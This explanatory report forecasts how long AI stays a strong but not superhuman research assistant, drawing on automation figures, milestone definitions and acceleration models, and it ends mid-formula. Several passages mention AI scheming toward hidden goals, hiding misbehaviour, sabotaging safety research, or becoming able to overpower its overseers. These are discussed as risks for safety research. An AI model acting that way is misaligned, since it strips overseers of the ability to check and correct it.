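# How Long AI Will Remain a Strong but Not Superhuman Research Assistant

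## What the research-assistant period is and what sets its length

The research-assistant period is the time when AI systems greatly help AI researchers but do not surpass the best of them at the whole job. Researchers previously wrote their own code and ran their own experiments, and AI tools were a convenience. Once the period ends, a company could keep improving its AI without human researchers. The leading AI companies entered the period in 2025 or 2026, depending on how one defines its start, so we can ask both how long it will last in total and how much of it is left.

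The best-documented case is Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Fortune (2026) reported that in January 2026 a company spokesperson said AI wrote between 70% and 90% of its code. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that by May, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code added to the company's codebase, up from the low single digits before February 2025. Engineers there now mostly set the goal and review the results.

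In September, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* published a measure that covers research more broadly, not only coding. It grades work on a scale from the research group Epoch AI, which Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains. At level AL0, no AI takes part. At AL3, the AI does large portions of a task under close human direction, and at AL4 it does most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. At AL5, it finds the problem, works out what to do, builds and tests a solution, and puts it into use, all without a human. In August 2026, Claude worked at AL4 in 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or higher, and none was at AL5. These figures are consistent with METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic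 in October 2026* (2026), which found progress running at about twice its earlier pace. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reported that much of this was because people were using AI as a research assistant.

### Where the period starts

The share of code that AI writes is easy to count but probably a poor guide to when the research-assistant period starts. Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* points out that AI lets people produce large amounts of very low-value code, which raises AI's share but adds little to output. The post guesses that a 90% share makes engineers less than twice as productive.

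A more useful marker is the acceleration factor, which is how many times faster AI progress is than a stated historical pace. One could, for instance, define the period as starting when the factor reaches 1.5 or 2. The factor depends on which historical pace is the baseline. METR's factor of about two, as thezvi quotes it in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, uses the pace from March 2024 to October 2025. Engineers were already using coding agents in the later months, so an older baseline might well give a larger factor for the same work.

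Forecasters also choose whether to compare AI-assisted progress with past progress or with progress in a world without AI help. Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) make the second comparison in *Takeoff Forecast*. They ask how many weeks of work without any AI newer than 2024 would yield as much algorithmic progress as one week with it. This isolates AI's contribution, whereas a comparison with the past also includes the effects of other changes, such as bigger budgets and more staff.

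Uplift, by contrast, is how many times more productive a person is at their own work with AI help than without it. A large uplift can go with a modest acceleration, because research also involves waiting for experiments to run and arguing about what the results mean. Kokotajlo and Lifland guessed that if AI made the coding part of research about a hundred times faster, research as a whole would run about five times faster.

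### Where it ends

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), a quantitative forecast of AI progress, has the most careful definitions of possible end points. Three of its milestones matter most.

| Milestone | What the AI can do | What people may still do better |
|---|---|---|
| Automated Coder (AC) | All of a leading project's coding: the project would move as fast with the AI and no human coders as with its human coders and no AI | Choosing problems, designing experiments, judging results |
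| Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) | All of the above, plus research judgement equal to a staff in which every researcher is as good as the best one | Work outside AI research |
| Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) | Virtually all cognitive tasks at or above the level of top experts; in practice, 95% of remote jobs in the United States after three months of preparation | Mainly physical work |

By definition, an AC may use up to 5% of the company's computing power, and a SAR may use up to 1% to choose and interpret experiments. An AI that needed all of the company's computing power to match human researchers would therefore not count. The model defines two further milestones by gaps in ability. A superintelligent AI researcher exceeds the company's best human researcher by twice the gap between that researcher and the median one. Artificial superintelligence exceeds the best humans by twice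 the gap between them and the median professional, at virtually every cognitive task.

The SAR is the natural end of the research-assistant period, because people still run the research at the AC, and TED-AI requires skills that have nothing to do with research. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) defines the SAR as roughly the point at which a company would rather fire all its human researchers and rely on AI than have the world's best human researchers working without AI. This compares AI alone with people alone, so it leaves open whether people working with AI would still beat AI alone. They might for some time, in which case a company with a SAR would have good reason to keep paying researchers. The blog Planned Obsolescence covers this case by defining AI research as fully automated if the leading company could fire its entire technical staff and see its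 progress on the relevant benchmarks slow by less than 25%.

Definitions also change over time. In the April 2025 version of the AI Futures Project's forecasts, a SAR had to do the best researcher's job thirty times faster and in thirty times as many copies. Since December 2025 it has only had to match the best researchers, so SAR dates forecast in early 2025 and late 2026 refer to different events.

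Kokotajlo and Lifland's 2025 forecast, which the AI Futures Project has since replaced, gives an idea of how much all this can change the answer. They measured time from the superhuman coder, an AI that can do any coding task the best engineer at a leading company can do, but much faster and more cheaply. In their median forecast, the SAR arrives about four months after the superhuman coder, the superintelligent AI researcher after eight months and artificial superintelligence after thirteen. They also estimated how long each step would take if people had to do all the work with a fixed supply of chips. Those medians were 4 years, 19 years and 95 years.

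The start marker has a similar effect. Suppose one person starts the period with the coding agents of early 2025 and ends it at TED-AI, while another starts it at the doubled pace of October 2026 and ends it at the AC. The first may count years and the second months, even if they agree about every event in between. More generally, Planned Obsolescence argues that for someone who expects powerful AI within a few years, changing the definition can easily double or triple the median forecast.

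Survey forecasts also depend on how the milestone is defined. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, report a survey of AI researchers whose median date was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. Better definitions would not remove all disagreement, since Sarma and colleagues also find that people with similar training, in the same organisations and with the same data, still reach very different conclusions.

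### Stages, and why the end may be blurred

AI researchers themselves tend to think in stages and not in dates. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, interviewed 25 of them in August and September 2025, from companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind and from universities. Seventeen described much the same path, which the study divides into three stages:

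1. **Research speedup.** AI raises everyone's productivity, but the pace still depends on how fast people can oversee the work.
2. **Collaboration.** AI carries out parts of a research project by itself while people keep the overall direction.
3. **Full loop automation.** AI runs complete research cycles, from the idea to the result. One professor expected that by then "the human will become the bottleneck" and that companies would try to remove it.

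The research-assistant period covers two stages, speedup and collaboration, which differ in who decides the next step rather than in speed. One company researcher imagined a fivefold gain in coding speed at the speedup stage and a three- to fivefold gain under collaboration. The interviews are weak evidence about the field as a whole, since the study invited 182 people and only 25 took part, ten of them through personal contacts and recommendations. The researchers also agreed only up to the point where AI becomes an autonomous developer, and they differed widely on what would happen after that and how fast.

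AI improves unevenly across kinds of work, though a scheme of stages suggests it gets better at everything together. Anthropic says its beginners get a specific fault to fix, such as a broken button. More experienced engineers get a goal, such as finding out why a network slows down under load, and the most senior people decide what the team should build next. Claude is very strong at the first kind of task and good at the second, but Anthropic reports large gaps in Claude's judgement about which goals to choose.

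A model can far outdo people at an experiment whose goal is fixed and still be bad at judging whether the experiment is worth running. In one of the company's regular tests, each new model gets code that trains a small AI system and has to make it run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times faster in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster.

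It is hard to predict how wide this gap will be when coding is fully automated. Kokotajlo and Lifland give a 15% chance that the first superhuman coder will already be a SAR or very close to one, partly because people have been poor at guessing which skills will be hard for machines. Otherwise, the coder may fall short because nobody has yet built training exercises for research judgement, because such training needs much more computing power, or because of a scientific obstacle, such as AI's need for far more examples than a person to learn the same thing.

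AI's uneven abilities could blur the end of the period in two ways. First, AI may take over some kinds of research years before others, with tuning training code going well before choosing research directions. Second, strengths can make up for weaknesses. A company might prefer a system with middling judgement that ran a thousand experiments while a human team ran ten. It would then count as a SAR on Lifland and Halstead's wording, but fail the AI Futures Model's requirement that its judgement match the best researcher's. TED-AI probably comes later than the SAR, because it requires top-expert skill at nearly everything and so leaves much less room for strengths to offset weaknesses. Second Thoughts' *Intermediate Superintelligence*, a blog post from the time of GPT-4, predicted a messy transition of this sort, with AI taking on progressively harder engineering tasks over years if not decades.

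### Measuring the distance that is left

To estimate the remaining time, forecasters need to measure how far today's AI is from the end point. They usually use the AI's time horizon. *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland, Jurkovic and FutureSearch, 2025) defines an AI with an R% time horizon of T as one that succeeds, on average, R% of the time at tasks that take people time T. The AI may finish those tasks much sooner than a person would.

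A model's time horizon depends heavily on the required success rate. Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of about 4 hours and 49 minutes at a 50% success rate but only 27 minutes at 80%, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. Time horizons have still grown quickly, from about four minutes for Claude Opus 3 in March 2024 to 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 two years later, according to Anthropic. Claude Mythos Preview then reached at least 16 hours, near the limit of what METR could measure with its existing tasks.

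If the time horizon doubles at a known rate, we can calculate how long it will take to reach a given level. In early 2025 the best model had an 80% time horizon of 15 minutes. Eli Lifland's median guess was that a superhuman coder would need a time horizon of ten years on METR's kind of task, while his co-author Nikola Jurkovic thought a month and a half would be enough. Those are about 20,000 and 250 working hours, which are 16 and 10 doublings away from 15 minutes. Their median estimate of the doubling time was four and a half months. If that rate held steady, which neither of them assumed, reaching Lifland's threshold would take six years and reaching Jurkovic's a little under four. Their disagreement about the required time horizon alone therefore changes the estimate by more than two years.

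Handling long tasks is also only part of the gap between AI and a company's engineers. In a second method, Lifland and his co-authors listed the other gaps and estimated how many months of progress at the 2024 pace each would take to close. Their medians were 18 months for longer tasks, 3 for very large codebases, 6 for working without outside feedback, about 7 for speed and cost, and smaller or catch-all amounts for the rest. The total is roughly three and a half years to reach a superhuman coder, not counting the additional time needed for research judgement.

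### Distance, speed and length

Once the distance is a number of years at a historical pace, the length of the period follows from how fast the field covers it. Let G be the remaining distance, in years of progress at the historical pace, and let m(t) be the acceleration factor at a time t from now. In a short interval dt the field covers m(t) × dt historical years of progress. The period ends at the time L when these pieces add up to G:

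∫₀ᴸ m(t) dt = G

This gives the part of the period that is left, and for the whole length one adds the time already gone.

This example uses G = 4 years as an illustration, because nobody has measured the real value. It matches Kokotajlo and Lifland's median for the distance from superhuman coder to SAR in cases where that distance isn't zero. Their 80% range was 1.5 to 10 years. If progress returns to its historical pace, m = 1 and L = 4 years. If it stays at twice that pace, m = 2 and L = 2 years. If m starts at 2 and doubles every year, then m(t) = 2 × 2ᵗ, and its integral from 0 to L is 2(2ᴸ − 1)/ln 2. Setting this equal to 4 gives 2ᴸ = 1 + 2 ln 2 ≈ 2.39, so L ≈ 1.25 years, or about 15 months.

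In that last case, the speed depends on the date. In a feedback loop, better AI speeds up the research that produces still better AI, so the speed depends on how much progress has already been made. The bottom row of this table assumes a strong loop, in which m starts at 2 and doubles with each historical year of progress covered.

| Acceleration factor | G = 2 years | G = 4 years | G = 8 years |
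|---|---|---|---|
| Stays at 1 | 2 years | 4 years | 8 years |
| Stays at 2 | 1 year | 2 years | 4 years |
| Starts at 2, doubles every calendar year | 9 months | 15 months | 23 months |
| Starts at 2, doubles with each historical year covered | 6 months | 8 months | 9 months |

The bottom row is an extreme case, since the factor would reach 32 by the end of a four-year distance, but it shows that when feedback is strong, the distance has little effect on the length of the period. The factor can also shrink. If m starts at 2 and halves every year, perhaps because money or chips run short, total progress never exceeds about 2.9 historical years, so with G = 4 the period does not end.

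Kokotajlo and Lifland's 2025 forecast used this method with much higher speeds. They put the factor at 5 when the superhuman coder arrives and 25 when the SAR does. Four years of progress would take about ten months at a constant factor of 5 and about two months at a constant 25. Their simulation, in which the factor rose during the period, gave a median of 0.3 years, or about four months. They also asked four forecasters from FutureSearch, whose median was 0.55 years.

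Using an uplift figure for m in the formula is a mistake. The AI Futures Project found a version of this mistake in its own earlier model, which assumed that if AI permanently doubled the productivity of software research, software would permanently improve twice as fast. But ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so a one-off doubling of research effort speeds up progress only temporarily. Effort has to keep rising to sustain the faster pace. This is one reason Lifland, Halstead and colleagues stress that making overall progress 1.7 times faster is a much bigger change than making employees 1.7 times more productive.

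People who disagree about L therefore disagree about the distance, the present speed, or how the speed will change. They dispute the distance mostly because nobody knows how far current systems are from good research judgement, or whether more training of the present kind will get them there. The present speed should be a matter of fact, but it depends on the baseline, and companies keep most of the relevant data private. How the speed will change depends on whether better AI speeds up research faster than the problems get harder and computing power runs short, and on whether companies or governments decide to slow down. Each extra year of distance adds six months to the period in a forecast that keeps the factor near 2, but an error of several years in the distance hardly changes a forecast that assumes strong feedback.

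## Why the length matters for forecasts and for safety research

The date when AI surpasses the best researchers depends on when it became a useful research assistant and how long it remains one. Two forecasters can agree about the first and still differ by a decade about when AI will surpass researchers. By late 2026 the research-assistant period has already begun, so nearly all the remaining uncertainty is about its length.

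In September, OpenAI announced an automated research intern in *Research acceleration* (2026). The system carries out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, eighteen months later, but someone could accept everything it reports about the intern and still not expect the researcher until 2038. Even confident forecasts leave the length of this period open. Simon Lermen reports in *Automating AI Research Poses Novel Risks* (2026) that Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a 60% chance of AI research without any human involvement by the end of 2028, which leaves a 40% chance that it happens later or never.

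### Why trends work better in a long period

Many forecasts of AI progress extend a past trend. Lermen combines two. The computing power available to AI companies doubles about every 7 months, and better algorithms halve the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every 8 months. Multiplying the two gains gives "effective compute", which doubles about every 3.7 months.

People did most of the research behind those figures. If AI assistance sped up the algorithmic part so that each halving took 4 months instead of 8, effective compute would double about every two and a half months. It would grow 26-fold in a year, compared with roughly ninefold on the old trend. After three years, a forecast based on the old trend would be too low by a factor of more than 20.

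If the period were long, forecasters would notice a change in the trend early and could correct for it. They would have years of data on how much AI help adds to progress, from systems fairly similar to the ones they want to predict. If it lasted only a year or two, they would have a few months of relevant data, and the old trend would stop holding just before the event they most need to predict. A long period could still end abruptly, because one missing skill could hold AI back for years and then arrive suddenly.

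A long period also gives more warning before it ends. OpenAI reports that people still stepped in at least once in over half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours, and that high-level planning makes up a minimal share of what its agents write. If those figures changed over five years, governments and researchers could anticipate the end of the period, but if they changed within one year, the first clear sign might come only months before it.

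### The plan that needs the time

*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) describes safety research as covering alignment (getting AI to aim at what its developers want), interpretability (understanding how a model works internally) and testing. Human researchers in these fields are few and slow. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025) that they may not have time to work out by themselves how to build superintelligence safely.

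Carlsmith would aim first for an AI that can safely do all the thinking involved in alignment research at least as well as the top human experts. He calls this an "alignment MVP", a term from the alignment researcher Jan Leike. MVP stands for minimum viable product, the simplest version that is good enough to use. Carlsmith thinks an alignment MVP is an easier target than an aligned superintelligence. Anyone who could build a trustworthy superintelligence could also build an alignment MVP, since the superintelligence could itself do expert-level alignment research, but the reverse may not be true. Many copies of the MVP could then work on aligning its successors. OpenAI's Superalignment team, led by Leike and Ilya Sutskever, adopted a similar plan in 2023. It gave itself four years, according to AXRP's podcast interview *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023).

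An alignment MVP by definition matches the top experts, so it arrives at about the end of the research-assistant period. The period is therefore mostly time to prepare. People and their assistants have to learn how to get expert-level work out of AI and how to tell good work from bad. Carlsmith is fairly optimistic about empirical research, where experiments can show that an idea is wrong. Carlsmith worries more about conceptual research, such as working out what a convincing safety argument would need to contain, because people can evaluate it only by thinking and arguing. Carlsmith proposes automating the empirical work first, then using it to test ways of checking the conceptual work, such as having AI systems debate each other. This takes time, and Carlsmith lists too little time as a way to fail even after a working alignment MVP exists.

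The plan also needs people to be able to check the results. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) describes a process in which each generation of AI helps gather evidence about whether the next is scheming, meaning pursuing a hidden objective. At first the AI runs experiments while people choose the targets and decide what the results imply. Later the AI invents methods and writes much of the safety assessment, and people act more like a funding body that reads reports on its grants. Even if no AI tries to deceive anyone, people may approve an assessment that is persuasive and wrong. Training an AI on human approval tends to leave the mistakes that people don't notice. Copies of one model also share blind spots, so ten studies that agree may provide little more evidence than one.

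Human checking could also fail because there is too much work to check. Lermen estimates that 10,000 AI agents would produce about a trillion tokens (short pieces of text) a day, roughly 10,000 times the 100 million or so words that 1,000 full-time human reviewers could read. People don't need to read everything, but they would increasingly depend on AI summaries of AI work. Human checking could fail before the research-assistant period ends, though with good tools it could outlast that period.

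Some AI safety researchers think that several years of roughly human-level AI would change much more than the research. By the time superhuman AI arrived, governments and the public would have lived with human-level systems and would know how much was at stake. Researchers could study misbehaviour in systems too weak to cause a catastrophe, and could trust those systems with sensitive jobs that they would not give to a superhuman one. Others reply that at some point an AI will become able to overpower the people overseeing it, and methods that worked on weaker systems will then have to work the first time, however much practice came before. Both points seem partly right, since years of practice would improve the odds on that first attempt but would not make a failure any less harmful.

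### Whether assistance helps safety as much as capabilities

A longer period would help less if assistants mainly sped up capabilities research, the work of making AI more able. There are good reasons to expect this. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) warns that safety research may be harder to speed up because safety is harder to measure, especially if AI systems hide their misbehaviour. Capabilities researchers can train a model, score it, change something and try again, but alignment researchers can't put a possibly dangerous AI in charge of something important to see whether it causes harm, so they have to rely on indirect tests.

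Alignment researchers also face a different standard of proof from capabilities researchers. According to *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026), they must show that nobody can make a system do certain things, rather than show what it can do. If a model passes 99.9% of its safety tests, the 0.1% it fails are more informative. OpenAI hopes that automated researchers will work on safety too, but says it "cannot assume" that progress in safety will keep pace.

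Where safety researchers do have good measures, AI already helps a great deal. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave AI agents ten known failures to fix in small models, including deception, sycophancy and leaking private information. Five agents worked on each failure for up to 48 hours. They read earlier papers, proposed training methods, tested them and shared the scores. Twenty-eight experienced researchers also had up to eight hours each to design a method. Their proposals covered seven of the ten failures. On all seven, the agents' best method beat the best human one, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. An agent cost about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for a researcher.

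The comparison favours the agents, because the human researchers could not test and revise their ideas and the agents' result was the best of about 150 noisy scores. Still, the best methods also worked on tests the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger. The bigger limitation is that people had already chosen the failures and the ways to measure them. Making those choices is much of the difficulty in the cases that worry Bowkis and colleagues.

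The gain can shrink quickly as research gets messier. In *I underestimated safety research speedups from safe AI*, an interpretability researcher estimated that better tools alone could make their project three to five times faster than a year earlier. Two months later, the estimate for the same research programme had fallen to 1.5 to 2 times. The team had moved from toy models to real ones, so experiments that used to take under an hour now took more than three hours, and the results were harder to interpret.

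In *Will we get automated alignment research before an AI Takeoff?*, Jan Wehner tries to rank research areas by how soon AI will make them ten times faster. Wehner scores five safety areas and five capabilities areas from 1 to 10 on seven factors, with higher scores meaning that AI should speed the area up sooner. The quality of feedback (weighted 2.5) and how much extra labour would help where computing power isn't the main limit (2.5) count the most. Reliance on routine engineering more than on new insight (1.5) and how short the tasks are (1) count for less. Companies' incentives (0.5), the risk that scheming AI sabotages the work (0.4) and the supply of training data (0.2) count the least.

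| Research area | Type | Feedback quality | Room for extra labour | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software that turns models into agents | Capabilities | 7.50 | 6.62 | 7.35 |
| Efficiency of training and running models | Capabilities | 9.12 | 5.25 | 7.09 |
| Making and selecting training data | Capabilities | 6.00 | 3.88 | 6.22 |
| Later-stage training methods | Capabilities | 7.38 | 4.38 | 6.21 |
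| Tests for dangerous abilities | Safety | 3.62 | 7.62 | 5.93 |
| AI control (limiting harm from untrusted AI) | Safety | 4.38 | 8.12 | 5.78 |
| Interpretability | Safety | 3.88 | 7.88 | 5.53 |
| Algorithms for initial training | Capabilities | 7.50 | 2.12 | 5.37 |
| Scalable oversight (using AI to help people check AI) | Safety | 3.88 | 6.75 | 4.76 |
| Alignment theory | Safety | 1.38 | 10.00 | 4.04 |

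Wehner's scores average 6.45 for the capabilities areas and 5.21 for the safety areas. They are a rough guide at best, because Wehner spent about a week on the work and combined personal judgements with ratings from three chatbots. The scores rank the areas but don't provide dates or sizes of speedup.

The result also depends heavily on the weight given to computing needs, which is disputed. Better feedback is capabilities research's largest advantage, but its need for computing power offsets nearly all of that advantage. Doubling the weight on computing needs would cut the gap between the averages from 1.24 points to about 0.14. Someone who expects a severe compute bottleneck should therefore be much less confident that capabilities research will speed up first.

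A reader of Wehner's post raised a separate objection about task length. The reader argued that once AI can do tasks that take several hours but not ones that take months, capabilities researchers will need very long tests to see whether a new model is better, while much alignment research could continue with short tasks. Wehner was happy to defer to the reader on this point.

Scores for whole areas also hide large differences within them. *What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?* (David Africa, 2026) divides alignment research into four kinds of work: carrying out a specified experiment, open-ended technical work, turning a vague worry into a precise question, and judging which directions matter. In March 2026, David Africa expected AI to do nearly all the specified work within a year. The forecast for making questions precise was that speed would only roughly double, with no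 large jump within 18 months.

### How much safety work fits into the period

A simple calculation brings the two sides together. Let N be the number of safety researchers, u their uplift and L the length of the period in years. The safety work done, measured in years of unassisted human research, is

W = L × N × u

With N and u fixed, a longer period always means more safety work. But L also depends on how fast capabilities advance. For a remaining distance G and a constant acceleration factor m, L = G/m as before, and so

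W = N × G × (u/m)

Suppose there are 100 safety researchers, a number chosen only for illustration, and the distance is four years, as in the earlier example. Without AI help, they would do 400 years of work before the end. The table shows the amount with AI help.

| Safety uplift | m = 1, period of 4 years | m = 2, period of 2 years | m = 4, period of 1 year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 600 | 300 | 150 |
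| 2.5 | 1,000 | 500 | 250 |
| 4 | 1,600 | 800 | 400 |

If AI makes safety researchers 1.5 times as productive but doubles the pace of capabilities progress, they get less done before this period ends than they would have without AI. The two effects cancel when the productivity multiplier, u, equals the capabilities multiplier, m.

Safety research has one advantage, because uplift for capabilities researchers doesn't speed up AI progress by the same factor. Thomas Kwa of METR (2026) puts the uplift from coding agents at Anthropic at about 2.5. Kwa also cites a rough rule from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, in which overall speed is the speedup of labour to the power 0.55 times the growth in computing power to the power 0.45. With computing power held constant, an uplift of 2.5 speeds up progress by a factor of about 1.7. Safety researchers with the same uplift, whose work needed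 little computing power, would get about 50% more done before the period ends than they would without AI. If their uplift were only 1.5 while capabilities researchers still had 2.5, they would get about 10% less done.

AI has to speed up all the safety work that matters. Suppose researchers spend half their time on experiments, which AI makes ten times faster, and half on conceptual work, which it makes 1.5 times faster. If they need both in fixed proportions, the overall uplift is 1/(0.5/10 + 0.5/1.5), or about 2.6. Even if experiments took no time, the uplift would be only 3. The extra work also has to be valuable, which is why METR (2026), in a survey of AI use, distinguishes uplift in speed from uplift in value.

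The number of human researchers matters less once companies can run AI researchers, because computing power can stand in for staff. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), an economic model of AI development, assumes that companies put 50% of their computing power into capabilities research and 5% into safety research, and that the pace of capabilities progress grows with the square root of the computing power used for it. On those assumptions, moving 5% of all computing power from capabilities to safety would double the safety share and slow capabilities progress by only about 5%. Companies would not need a longer period to do this, provided that AI could do the safety research that matters.

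Whether a longer period helps safety research depends on why it is longer. If capabilities advance more slowly, because of a compute bottleneck or deliberate pacing, researchers do more safety work for each step in capabilities. If the period is longer because AI has more steps to go before it becomes superhuman, researchers do more safety work in total but the same amount per step. That is enough for safety problems of a fixed size, but not for those that grow with each new model.

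### Starting now or waiting for better assistants

The length of this period also affects which research people should start today. If an engineering project needs two years of work and assistants will triple the team's productivity a year from now, a team that starts immediately finishes in 16 months. A team that waits a year finishes in 20 months but works for only eight of them, which leaves a year for something else. The four-month delay may be worth it if the period is long, but if the period is very short, the result could come too late to use. Waiting saves little time on conceptual work if assistants barely speed it up. Africa therefore advises funders to stop paying mainly for people who carry out experiments and to invest in researchers with good judgement about what to study.

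Vladimir Nesov argues in *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research* (2025) that projects which would take people decades can still be worthwhile if the period is short. People could hand even a very incomplete theory to later AIs, which could develop it much faster. Without it, people would have to rely more on the AIs' own judgement about what to study. Nesov has in mind fields such as decision theory, which may have no practical use for a long time.

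Replies to the post raise serious difficulties. One reader guesses that a short period makes such research about a tenth as valuable, since the same hours could go into making current systems safer or into policy. A mistaken theory might also misdirect AI researchers. Another reader points out that someone has to choose to devote computing power to the idea, so its supporters may first need to convince the leaders of AI companies. Others think companies will keep selling access to models nearly as good as their best, which would let outside researchers pursue the idea themselves.

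Nesov's argument seems strongest for work that clarifies a problem and explains how to recognise a solution, because both would help an assistant and the people checking it. It is weaker for a long project that has value only when finished. Wehner similarly suggests writing detailed research proposals now and building benchmarks and test cases that later AI systems can use.

### How much time institutions have

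Governments can't rely on assistants to the same extent, because many of their delays have little to do with research. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) imagine the events of the past century happening ten times faster, so that the Cuban Missile Crisis would have lasted 31 hours. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations, later wrote that if the Americans had had only 24 hours to decide, they would probably have taken a much riskier course.

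Official procedures can be slow even in an emergency. The US drug regulator held a key meeting on the Pfizer-BioNTech COVID vaccine almost a month after the trial results came out, possibly in part because it has to give 15 days' public notice. AI could help officials read evidence and draft rules, but notice periods, elections and negotiations would still take time.

MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that people can leave some problems to a later, trustworthy superintelligence, but others will arrive before it does or will be solvable only for a limited time. For example, countries might agree to share power over advanced AI while nobody knows who will lead, but refuse once one of them is ahead. A short period would force governments to settle such matters before they had much evidence about the systems involved. A law that takes three years to draft, pass and bring into force would cover the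 second half of a six-year period, but would take effect a year after a two-year period had ended.

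## The view that the period will end within a year or two

Several prominent forecasters think the research-assistant period could end within a year or two. In November 2026 the AI Futures Project forecast that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027. Paul Christiano, who runs the Alignment Research Center and sits on the board of OpenAI's foundation, put the chance of superintelligence within a year at about one in three in Dwarkesh Patel's interview *Paul Christiano* (2026). Patel, a podcaster, would have said earlier in the year that superintelligence was most of a decade away, but his *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026) describes AI as good as the best human AI researchers as "only a couple of years away, and possibly only a couple of months away". Jack Clark, who gave a 60% chance of AI research without people by the end of 2028, also gave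 a 30% chance by 2027, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic co-founder maps out how recursive AI improvement could outpace the humans*.

These forecasts are about different events. Superintelligence is a much harder target than a SAR. Clark forecasts an AI that trains a more powerful successor with no human involved. Such an AI might still work more slowly than the best human team, so it would not necessarily be superhuman. The AI Futures Project and Christiano also assume that nobody deliberately slows down AI development. But all of these forecasters expect AI to speed up its own improvement, and the case for a short period depends mostly on how strong that effect is.

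### How the feedback loop works

*Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) examines what an AI could achieve if it could do every part of AI research, from choosing the questions to testing the results, but the supply of chips stopped growing. Chip factories take years to build, whereas a company can use a better algorithm almost at once, so a feedback loop in which AI improves AI could run much faster if it needed only software than if it needed new hardware.

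The loop starts with a very large workforce, because once a company has trained one AI researcher, it can run as many copies as its chips allow. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026), by Chan, Winter and colleagues including Davidson and Clark, estimates how many that would be. OpenAI can generate about ten trillion tokens a day, and in one set of tests AI agents used about 500,000 tokens on research tasks of up to eight hours, roughly a researcher's working day. Dividing the first number by the second gives the equivalent of 20 million researchers, with a possible error of a factor of ten either way, while the leading companies employ thousands.

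This estimate assumes that an expert-level AI would cost no more to run than today's models. OpenAI would also have to stop serving its customers to use all its capacity for research. Still, a thousandth of that capacity would be equivalent to 20,000 researchers.

Speed matters too, because many steps in research have to happen in order. A million slow copies of an AI may finish a project only slightly sooner than a thousand would, but copies that do a day's work in an hour can finish it much sooner.

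The copies then help build better successors. They may find ways to run AI more efficiently, which lets the company run more copies on the same chips, or better ways to train it, which makes each copy more capable. Either improvement strengthens the workforce that looks for the next one. Chan and colleagues think that even at the present pace of efficiency gains, an automated workforce would grow a hundredfold within months or years. The number of researchers in the United States took seven decades to grow that much.

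### Whether the loop speeds up or fades

Research also gets harder as people use up the easy discoveries, so a growing workforce doesn't guarantee faster progress. The returns to research, r, show which effect is larger. If r is 1.5, doubling the total research ever done doubles software efficiency one and a half times.

Suppose AI does all the research on a fixed supply of chips, and doubling software efficiency doubles the workforce. Each doubling of efficiency then needs 2^(1/r) times as much research as the one before, but twice as many researchers are doing it. The time it takes, compared with the previous doubling, is therefore

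2^(1/r) ÷ 2 = 2^(1/r − 1)

With r = 1.5, each doubling needs about 1.59 times as much research as the last and takes 0.79 times as long. If the first takes 6 months, the next takes about 4.8 and the one after that 3.8, and the entire infinite series takes about 29 months. With r = 0.7, each doubling needs 2.7 times as much research and takes 1.35 times as long, so progress continues but keeps slowing down.

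The table shows how long software efficiency would take to double ten times, an increase of about a thousandfold. The first doubling takes 6 months in every row.

| r | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1.35 | 27 years |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 5 years |
| 1.2 | 0.89 | 3 years 2 months |
| 1.5 | 0.79 | 2 years 2 months |
| 1.9 | 0.72 | 1 year 9 months |

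The forecast changes most as r goes from 0.7 to 1.2. The difference between an r of 1.5 and 1.9 changes it by only a few months, so whether r is above or below 1 matters much more than exactly how high it is.

The formula can't hold forever, because with r = 1.5 it implies infinitely many doublings within 29 months. As Chan and colleagues point out, r must eventually fall below 1 as software approaches physical limits, and nobody knows how much improvement is possible before then. The formula is more useful for estimating the first few doublings than the end point.

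### How good the estimates of r are

To estimate r, researchers compare how fast software has improved with how fast research effort has grown. If efficiency doubled every 12 months while research effort doubled every 18, r would be about 1.5. Eth and Davidson made this comparison with data from several fields. In image recognition, for example, the computing power needed to run a program at a fixed accuracy fell 18-fold between 2012 and 2017. They concluded that software was probably improving faster than research effort was growing, which would put r above 1.

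Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill later estimated r for three areas of AI research. Their central estimates lie between 1.2 and 1.9, but the 90% intervals are wide: 0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71 and 1.07 to 3.21. Two of the three intervals include values at which the loop would fade.

Chan and colleagues use these estimates in a more general model:

dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

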